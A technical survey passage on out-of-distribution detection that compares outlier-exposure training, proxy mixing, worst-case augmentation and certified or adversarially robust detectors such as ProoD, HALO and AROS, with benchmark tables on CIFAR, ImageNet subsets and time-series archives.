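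| Test outliers | CIFAR-10 as ID, discriminator | CIFAR-10 as ID, DPN | CIFAR-100 as ID, discriminator | CIFAR-100 as ID, DPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 99.0% | 99.0% | 84.8% | 94.5% |
| STL-10 | 93.7% | 85.3% | 90.7% | 96.8% |
| LSUN scenes | 98.9% | 99.3% | 91.2% | 96.5% |
| Places365 scenes | 98.8% | 98.9% | 88.2% | 94.5% |
| Textures | 99.7% | 99.7% | 65.4% | 85.2% |

The two discriminators were trained on the same task with the labels swapped. As Nandy and colleagues point out, an unfamiliar image that one places among the outliers is therefore one that the other should rate as more like ID data. Textures belong to neither dataset but apparently fall on the CIFAR-100 side of the boundary, so the detector looks nearly perfect on them when CIFAR-100 supplies the proxies and poor when it supplies the ID data.

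Part of the drop has another cause, since the DPN also did worse with CIFAR-100 as the ID data. The DPN figures also slightly overstate its performance, because Nandy and colleagues chose the best of several scores for each test set.

The discriminator's 93.7% on STL-10 is less impressive than it looks because nine of the ten STL-10 classes also occur in CIFAR-10. Most of these "outliers" therefore show familiar objects from a different source, and a detector of new classes should accept them.

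Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni (2026) ran a broader test in *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection*, using 158 time-series datasets from two archives, UCR (one measured variable) and UEA (several). Each dataset served in turn as the ID data. Near outliers came from the same kind of measurement as the ID data, such as another set of heart recordings, and far outliers came from a different kind, such as sound. The researchers trained with one type of outlier and tested on the other, in both directions.

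Their method, HyperTF, learns features from both the signal and its frequencies, and places each class around its own direction on a sphere. With proxies, an extra loss pushes their features away from those of ID samples. The table shows the percentage of outliers missed:

| Training | UCR, near | UCR, far | UEA, near | UEA, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperTF, no proxies | 12.91 | 2.12 | 6.05 | 3.30 |
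| HyperTF, mismatched proxies | 12.56 | 1.90 | 4.94 | 4.21 |
| HyperTF, mismatched proxies with MixOE | 12.54 | 1.92 | 4.88 | 3.03 |
| Binary classifier, mismatched proxies | 13.28 | 3.07 | 13.27 | 7.36 |
| OE, mismatched proxies | 72.59 | 69.23 | 76.06 | 69.25 |

Mismatched proxies improved HyperTF a little in three of the four tests and harmed it in the fourth, where the detector was trained only on near outliers. In that test, misses fell slightly in each of the five largest groups of far outliers but rose from 1.32% to 5.55% in the remaining group, which combines the less common kinds of measurement. Lunardi and colleagues note that the near outliers formed a smaller and less varied training set, so the direction of the mismatch isn't the only possible cause of the harm.

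Outlier Exposure (OE) did much worse. A plain softmax score without proxies missed 66.99% of near outliers on UCR and 62.54% on UEA. Compared with this baseline, training with far outliers had a relative scoring bias of about −6 points on UCR and −14 points on UEA.

The benchmark doesn't measure how much the mismatch itself worsened detection, because it has no run with matching outliers. It also doesn't test how well a binary classifier's own output detects outliers, because Lunardi and colleagues discarded that output and scored inputs by the distance of their features from the in-distribution data.

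### Whether detectors answer the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the whole field has a deeper problem than poor proxies, which is that its scores don't directly measure whether an input comes from a different distribution. A score such as softmax measures whether the classifier is unsure which known label to assign, and a distance score measures whether an input's features are far from those of the training data.

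A classifier's features and confidence can fail to show whether an input is OOD. A network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks had little reason to learn what distinguishes dogs from cats, and a distance score separated dogs from the ID images with an AUROC of only 53.7%. ImageNet photographs that show several objects leave a classifier unsure even though they are ID. Across 14 models and three outlier sets, softmax missed an average of 66.5% of outliers at the usual threshold.

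Li and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to separate ID features from the features of the actual test outliers. Even these classifiers made errors, which the researchers call irreducible for any method that uses the same features. That claim is too strong, because a nonlinear detector might separate features that a linear one can't.

These failures are reasons to train on outliers, but Li and colleagues think that doing so doesn't solve the basic problem. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outlier exposure (OE), using 597 classes of small ImageNet photographs as proxies. Detection improved on most sets of new classes but not on MNIST digits, which look nothing like the proxies. Accuracy also fell by over 10% on images of known classes that differed in style or source, a covariate shift that a good classifier should handle.

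The test sets for covariate shift were STL-10, CINIC-10 and a version of CIFAR-10 damaged by noise, blur and other corruptions. STL-10 and much of CINIC-10 come from ImageNet, as the proxies did, so OE may have trained the network to be unsure about photographs from that source. That could explain some of the loss on those two sets, but it can't explain the loss on the damaged CIFAR-10 images.

Accuracy on ordinary ID images also fell noticeably, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues found almost no change after briefly fine-tuning with OE. The training procedure or the choice of proxies may matter as much as the OE loss. A separate discriminator would not change the classifier's accuracy, but it might reject the same photographs, leaving the classifier's answers for them unused.

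Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra outlier class. The network detected bottles and cans as outliers but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. They conclude that an outlier class works only when its training examples represent the outliers that will appear in use, a requirement they consider unrealistic in areas such as autonomous driving.

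Their objection that an OE classifier can still assign inputs only to ID classes is weaker. Bitterwolf and colleagues showed that an ideal OE classifier's confidence depends on the probability that an input is ID rather than a proxy, so having only ID outputs does not prevent the classifier from using that information.

Li and colleagues end by calling for methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. A discriminator already does this for the proxies it was trained on. But the probability that an input comes from "a different distribution" in general is undefined until someone specifies which distribution and how common its inputs are. Their criticism of outlier training is therefore best read as a criticism of the mismatch between proxies and real outliers, and it applies equally to the methods they call for.

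### Mixing proxies

Yao and colleagues try to make a fixed set of proxies more varied by blending them. Their method, diverseMix, combines two proxies $x_i$ and $x_j$ into a new one:

$$\hat x = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \lambda \sim \text{Beta}(\hat s_i\alpha,\, \hat s_j\alpha)$$

The weights $\hat s_i$ and $\hat s_j$ add up to one, and the proxy that the current model scores as more in-distribution gets the larger weight. On average, $\lambda$ equals $\hat s_i$, so if $\hat s_i$ is 0.9, the first proxy contributes an average of 90% of the blend. This weighting concentrates training on outliers that the model doesn't yet reject.

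The theory assumes that a blend of two classes belongs to neither of them, and treats blends as additional outliers that could occur in use. But cameras rarely produce images that blend two objects, such as a chair and a fish. If blends cover no real outliers, the distribution-shift term stays the same, which is consistent with the theorem because it guarantees only that the bound doesn't increase. A blend of a wolf and a fox might even resemble a dog, and if dogs are an in-distribution class, training on that blend would push the detector to reject in-distribution images.

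Blending nevertheless worked well in the experiments. The results below are averages over six outlier sets, with the same energy loss in each row:

| Treatment of proxies | FPR95, CIFAR-10 | FPR95, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.43% | 16.30% |
| Ordinary blending | 4.00% | 12.56% |
| diverseMix | 1.92% | 8.51% |

The reason for the improvement is less certain. Yao and colleagues attribute it to the change in what the images show, because random colour changes, which preserve the subject, made detection worse in their main results (24.36% on CIFAR-100). But the figure for the same treatment in their appendix is 14.47%, which is better than no treatment and close to ordinary blending. If the appendix is right, some of the benefit may come from making the proxies harder to memorise.

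The averages also include results on images that have an easy cue. The CIFAR-100 detector missed 8.16% of LSUN scenes cut into small patches but only 0.01% of LSUN scenes shrunk to the same size. Shrinking keeps more of each scene in view, which may help, but such a large difference suggests that the detector also responds to the shrinking itself. Blending two images to make a proxy can't remove such a cue if both images have it.

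### Training on the worst case

Another repair alters the proxies to make them as difficult as possible. Distributional-Augmented OOD Learning (DAL), which Wang, Fang and colleagues introduced in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), considers every distribution within a certain distance of the proxies and trains on the worst one:

$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{ID}}(\theta) + \lambda \max_{Q:\, W(Q,\,P_{\text{aux}}) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim Q}\big[\ell_{\text{OE}}(x';\theta)\big]$$

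The first term is the ordinary classification loss, and $\ell_{\text{OE}}$ is the OE loss for one outlier. The Wasserstein distance $W$ is the smallest average distance samples of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. In practice, DAL moves the proxies' features instead of their pixels.

If the distribution of real outliers is within distance $\rho$ of the proxy distribution, their average loss can't exceed the worst case that DAL trains against. But the developer has to guess $\rho$, and a few remote outliers can make the required value large. If 10% of real outliers are at least 20 units from every proxy, $\rho$ must be at least 2 even if the rest match perfectly. If $\rho$ is too large, the worst case may include proxies moved into the ID data, and the classifier then learns to be less confident on ID inputs.

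*Out-of-distribution Detection with Implicit Outlier Transformation* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) introduces DOE, which alters the proxies indirectly by changing the network's weights in the direction that most increases the OE loss. In a linear layer, replacing the weights $W$ with $W(I+A)$ is equivalent to replacing each input $x$ with $(I+A)x$, so changing the weights acts like transforming the data. Training against the worst such change prepares the detector for the outliers these transformations can produce. The method assumes that the real outliers are among them.

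Worst-case training suits near outliers because the loss is highest where the classifier is still confident, usually close to the in-distribution data. It might also make the classifier rely less on a shortcut, since removing the cue is one way to make a proxy harder to recognise. It helps little with outliers that no small change to the proxies could produce.

Learned changes don't always beat plain OE. Yao and colleagues report that DivOE, a related method that alters the proxy images themselves, missed 11.41% of outliers on CIFAR-10, compared with 9.66% for OE. On CIFAR-100, DivOE missed 18.91% and OE missed 19.54%.

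### Holding out whole families of outliers

Testing a detector on new samples from the same source as the proxies measures only how well it has learned that source. Bitterwolf and colleagues' separate discriminator scored perfectly on such a test but did badly on CIFAR-100 images. A test for mismatch between the proxies and the real outliers has to use a family of outliers that was entirely excluded from training.

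A developer with six families of stand-in outliers, for instance, can train on five, test on the sixth, and repeat until each family has been tested. The held-out family must not be used to choose the settings or the threshold. Families should differ in source as well as subject, because two sets of images resized with the same software may share a cue that the classifier could pick up.

Two comparisons make the result easier to interpret. Comparing it with a detector trained without proxies shows whether the other five families helped at all with the sixth. Comparing it with a detector trained on separate samples of the sixth family shows how much the mismatch reduced performance. The time-series benchmark lacks this second comparison.

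Each of the three kinds of mismatch needs different held-out data. Holding out a family unlike any of the others tests for a coverage gap, and holding out the family closest to the ID data tests how the detector handles near outliers. To look for a shortcut, the developer can resize and compress ID photographs in the same way as the proxies and count how many the detector now flags. Taking ID data and proxies from one collection, as Shen and colleagues did with ImageNet-1K, removes differences in source but doesn't test what happens when real outliers come from elsewhere.

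Results for each family matter more than the average, which can hide a failure like the one on the rarer time series. Testing on only a few families can also miss failures. A detector that fails on a quarter of all families would still pass all ten in a random sample about 6% of the time, and collecting more images from those ten would not lower that figure.

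## Inputs altered to pass as in-distribution

In the tests so far, the outliers differed from the proxies by accident. Someone can also alter an OOD input deliberately so that it passes as in-distribution, and a very small change is usually enough. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) used Outlier Exposure (OE) to train a CIFAR-10 classifier, which separated house numbers from ID images with an AUROC of 97.3%. They then changed each pixel value of the house numbers by at most 1% of its range, choosing the changes to raise the classifier's confidence. The AUROC fell to 0.0%, meaning that practically every altered house number received a higher confidence score than every ID image.

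Such small changes work because an image has so many pixel values. Suppose a discriminator's logit rises or falls at a rate of 0.5 per unit of change in each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. Moving every value by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the logit adds about 15.4 to it, enough to lower the probability of being OOD from 99.99% to about 0.2%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically move the logit by only 0.3. A detector can therefore work well on noisy photographs and still fail completely against an attacker.

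Training on unaltered proxies doesn't prevent this, because the loss depends only on the network's output at those proxies. Once the network confidently rejects a proxy, the loss there is close to zero, even if the score rises steeply for nearby inputs.

### What the attacker may change

The usual threat model gives the attacker full knowledge of the network but limits the size of the change. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an altered version $z'$ of an outlier $z$ must satisfy

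$$\max_i |z'_i - z_i| \le \epsilon$$

Most of the experiments below set $\epsilon$ to 8/255, or about 0.031, while Meinke and colleagues mainly use 0.01. A person would still see a house number after a change of either size.

The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes repeated small steps that raise the ID score $S$:

$$z_{t+1} = \Pi\big(z_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla S(z_t))\big)$$

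Each step moves every pixel value up or down by $\alpha$, and $\Pi$ resets any value outside the permitted range to the nearest limit.

An attacker can also alter ID inputs so that the system rejects them. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) tests attacks in both directions, separately and together. Meinke and colleagues leave ID images unaltered, partly because protecting them lowers classification accuracy.

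Worst-case AUROC is the probability that a random ID input $x$ outscores the best permitted version of a random outlier $z$:

$$P\Big(S(x) > \max_{\|z'-z\|_\infty \le \epsilon} S(z')\Big)$$

For a large network, nobody can compute this maximum exactly. An attack finds one high-scoring version but may miss a higher one, so the AUROC under attack is an upper limit on the worst-case AUROC. A mathematical bound on the score gives a lower limit, called the guaranteed AUROC.

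### Training on altered proxies

The most direct defence is to attack the proxies during training. The loss for each proxy becomes the largest loss that a permitted change can cause:

$$L = L_{\text{ID}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\text{proxies}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(x'+\delta)\Big]$$

A short PGD attack approximates the maximum at each training step.

ATOM, a 2021 method, combines this idea with an extra class. Lyons Keenan and colleagues describe it as attacking only some of the proxies, pushing them closer to the detector's boundary. The original paper claimed an almost perfect AUROC under attack at 8/255, but Meinke and colleagues attacked the published models again and found little robustness even at 0.01. On house numbers, AUROC fell from 99.6% to 8.6% for the CIFAR-10 model and from 93.6% to 0.2% for the CIFAR-100 model.

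These defences are easy to overrate because training flattens the score around each proxy. The gradient can then be exactly zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow even if a higher score exists nearby. Meinke and colleagues therefore combined several attacks, including one that doesn't use gradients, and started them from different points, such as a low-contrast version of the image.

*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) introduces the Adversarially Trained Discriminator (ATD), which builds on the version of Kong and Ramanan's OpenGAN that trains on both real and generated outlier features. ATD takes its features from a classifier already trained to resist attacks. During training, ATD attacks the ID images and the real proxy outliers, but not the generated outliers, since the generator already learns to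 fool the discriminator.

The table gives average AUROC over eight outlier sets, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and $\epsilon$ = 8/255:

| Method | No attack | Outliers altered | ID images altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenGAN on features | 97.1% | 42.5% | 47.3% | 26.6% |
| ATOM | 98.3% | 44.7% | 15.6% | 6.7% |
| ATD | 94.3% | 86.2% | 83.7% | 69.3% |

Much of ATD's robustness comes from the features. When both groups were altered, using an ordinary feature extractor lowered the AUROC from 69.3% to 2.9%, while training the discriminator without attacks lowered it only to 51.1%.

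The averages also include easy outliers such as handwritten digits. With CIFAR-100 images as the outliers and both groups altered, two published results are worse than random scores would give. Lyons Keenan and colleagues measured 35.0% for ATD, and Mirzaei and Mathis (2024) measured 37.1% in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*.

### ProoD: a bound in place of an attack

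Meinke and colleagues propose ProoD, a detector whose guarantee doesn't depend on finding the strongest attack. They first train a discriminator with only five layers, plus pooling, to separate ID images from proxies. If $g(x)$ is its logit, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[\log(1+e^{-g(x)})\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{proxies}}\big[\log(1+e^{\bar g(x')})\big]$$

This is ordinary cross-entropy, except that $\bar g(x')$ is an upper bound on the logit over every permitted change to the proxy.

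Interval bound propagation computes $\bar g$. It starts with the range of each pixel value and works out the range of each unit, layer by layer. To find a unit's upper limit, it uses the upper limits of inputs with positive weights and the lower limits of inputs with negative weights. For example, a unit that computes $2a - 3b + 1$ has the value 1.4 when $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.2$. If $a$ and $b$ can each change by up to 0.01, the value stays between 1.35 and 1.45.

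The calculation is fast, but its bounds can be wider than necessary because it doesn't account for relations between units. If two units both equal $a$, their difference is always zero, but the bound allows anything from −0.02 to 0.02. This extra width can build up over many layers, which is a reason to keep the discriminator small.

The next step combines the discriminator's output, $p(\text{in} \mid x)$, with an ordinary classifier's probabilities, so that the confidence is the score $s_3$ of Bitterwolf and colleagues, which falls towards $1/K$ as $p(\text{in} \mid x)$ falls. No class probability can exceed 1, so if $\bar p$ is the highest value of $p(\text{in} \mid x)$ that the bound allows around an outlier,

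$$\text{confidence} \le \frac{1}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\bar p$$

With ten classes and $\bar p = 0.2$, confidence can't exceed 28% however badly the attack misleads the classifier, so the classifier can be any network.

Finally, Meinke and colleagues freeze the discriminator, add a constant to its logit, and train the classifier with the OE loss on the combined output. The constant is necessary because the discriminator's training treats ID images and worst-case outliers as equally common, so the discriminator gives ID images too low a probability of being ID. On CIFAR-10 the constant is 3, which multiplies the odds of being ID by about 20. The constant also weakens the guarantee considerably. In the example, it raises $\bar p$ from 0.2 to 0.83 and the limit on confidence from 28% to 85%, which is useful only if many ID images receive confidence above 85%.

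The design also fixes the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues proved ReLU networks have far from the training data. The discriminator's last layer has only negative weights, and it receives ReLU outputs, which are never negative. As those outputs grow, the logit falls without limit and the confidence tends to $1/K$.

The results below are AUROC in per cent, with $\epsilon$ = 0.01. "Animals" means nine groups of animals from ImageNet.

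| ID data, outliers | OE, no attack | ProoD, no attack | OE, attacked | ProoD, attacked | ProoD, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 images | 91.1 | 89.8 | 0.9 | 46.8 | 46.1 |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 97.3 | 98.3 | 0.0 | 54.1 | 53.3 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 images | 77.4 | 76.6 | 0.2 | 17.4 | 17.3 |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers | 92.3 | 91.5 | 0.0 | 19.8 | 19.7 |
| Animals, flowers | 96.9 | 96.9 | 0.2 | 58.0 | 57.5 |
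| Animals, aircraft | 99.7 | 99.8 | 0.4 | 67.9 | 67.4 |

ProoD classifies unaltered images about as accurately as OE. Its accuracy is 94.99% on CIFAR-10, against 94.91% for OE, and 77.16% on CIFAR-100, against 77.25% for OE. GOOD, an earlier method that certifies the classifier itself, has similar guarantees on CIFAR-10 but an accuracy of only about 87%.

ProoD's AUROC under attack is so close to its guaranteed AUROC that the two determine the worst case almost exactly, which is rare. Meinke and colleagues also combined ProoD's discriminator with a CIFAR-10 classifier that was trained to resist attacks on ID images and had an accuracy of 87.35%. This combination kept an AUROC of 75.6% on attacked CIFAR-100 images, but its guaranteed AUROC was only 14.3%, so the true worst case could lie anywhere between the two.

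### What the certificate leaves out

A guaranteed AUROC of around 50% gives almost no protection at the usual threshold. At the threshold where ProoD accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, it also accepts 48.0% of unaltered CIFAR-100 images and 99.7% of attacked ones. On average, the attacked images score lower than about 47% of CIFAR-10 images, but almost none fall below the threshold.

The discriminator alone can give a guarantee at this threshold, but it's a much weaker detector than the full ProoD model. With flowers as the outliers, the discriminator misses 59.2% of unaltered images and is guaranteed to miss at most 65.2% of altered ones. The full model misses only 18.5% of unaltered images but has no guarantee for altered ones.

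Each certificate covers only the permitted pixel changes around one input. It doesn't cover a rotated image, a sticker over part of a sign, or an in-distribution image altered to make the system reject it. Larger pixel changes need a new calculation. For changes of up to 8/255, the guaranteed AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 images drops from 46.1% to 39.2%.

A certificate also doesn't show that the detector recognises a new kind of outlier. If the discriminator gives an unaltered outlier a 99% probability of being ID, the upper bound is at least 99%, which is correct but useless. Something similar happened with smooth noise when CIFAR-100 was the ID data. The discriminator alone had an AUROC of 29.6% without an attack and a guaranteed 26.4% with one, so its ranking was stable but worse than chance. Certified training therefore still needs proxies that resemble the real outliers.

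### Robust detectors since ProoD

Lyons Keenan and colleagues train one classifier, HALO, against attacks on both in-distribution images and stand-in outliers. Training keeps the usual classification and outlier exposure losses and adds a penalty for any difference between the classifier's outputs on an image and on its altered version. Another loss term limits the drop in accuracy. In a two-dimensional test, training against attacks on only one of the two groups did not meaningfully protect the other.

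They retrained earlier methods for comparison, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and small ImageNet photographs as proxies. Averaged over six outlier sets, the AUROC figures at 8/255 were:

| Method | No attack | Outliers altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OE | 96.6% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| ATOM | 96.7% | 64.6% | 0.5% |
| ATD | 88.0% | 72.3% | 48.9% |
| HALO | 91.1% | 79.6% | 61.8% |

Mirzaei and Mathis's method, AROS, samples virtual outliers as VOS does, but from the features of a classifier trained to resist attacks. A further layer then moves each feature vector according to a learned differential equation. Training gives ID features and virtual outliers separate stable resting points, so a slightly displaced vector should return to its resting point.

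With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 images as the outliers, AROS's AUROC fell from 88.2% to 80.1% with both groups altered, and to 76.4% under the strongest attack tested. With ImageNet as the ID data and textures as the outliers, it fell from 78.3% to 69.2% at 4/255. These results are much better than HALO's, but they are only upper limits on the worst-case AUROC, because the stability theorem applies to small displacements near a resting point and gives no limit for a particular change in pixels. Stronger attacks could lower them, as they did ATOM's.

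*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) presents ROSS, a method that requires no retraining. ROSS adds random noise to 25 copies of an input and takes the median of their scores. If the median is high enough to suggest an in-distribution input, ROSS adds a bonus that is larger when the 25 scores are closer together.

On CIFAR-10, one version of ROSS had an average AUROC of 84.7% without an attack. Altering the outliers reduced this to 78.8% at 2/255 and 54.3% at 8/255, compared with 3.5% for the underlying score alone at 8/255. However, the attack in these main tests followed the gradient of the underlying score, so an attacker who accounted for the noise might do better. The paper covers such adapted attacks separately and acknowledges that adversarial training may still be the better defence against stronger attacks.

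The gap between clean and attacked performance remains large. Altering outliers by up to 8/255 lowers HALO's AUROC by about 12 points on average and 16 points on CIFAR-100 images. If the attacker can also alter ID images, the drops are 29 and 35 points. HALO also starts about 5 points below ordinary OE on unaltered inputs. AROS has the smallest gap, 8 points on CIFAR-100 images under the standard attack, but that result comes only from its own tests. The gap is much wider for guaranteed performance. On the same pair of datasets, ProoD drops 44 points, from 89.8% to a guaranteed 46.1%, even though the allowed changes are only a third as large.
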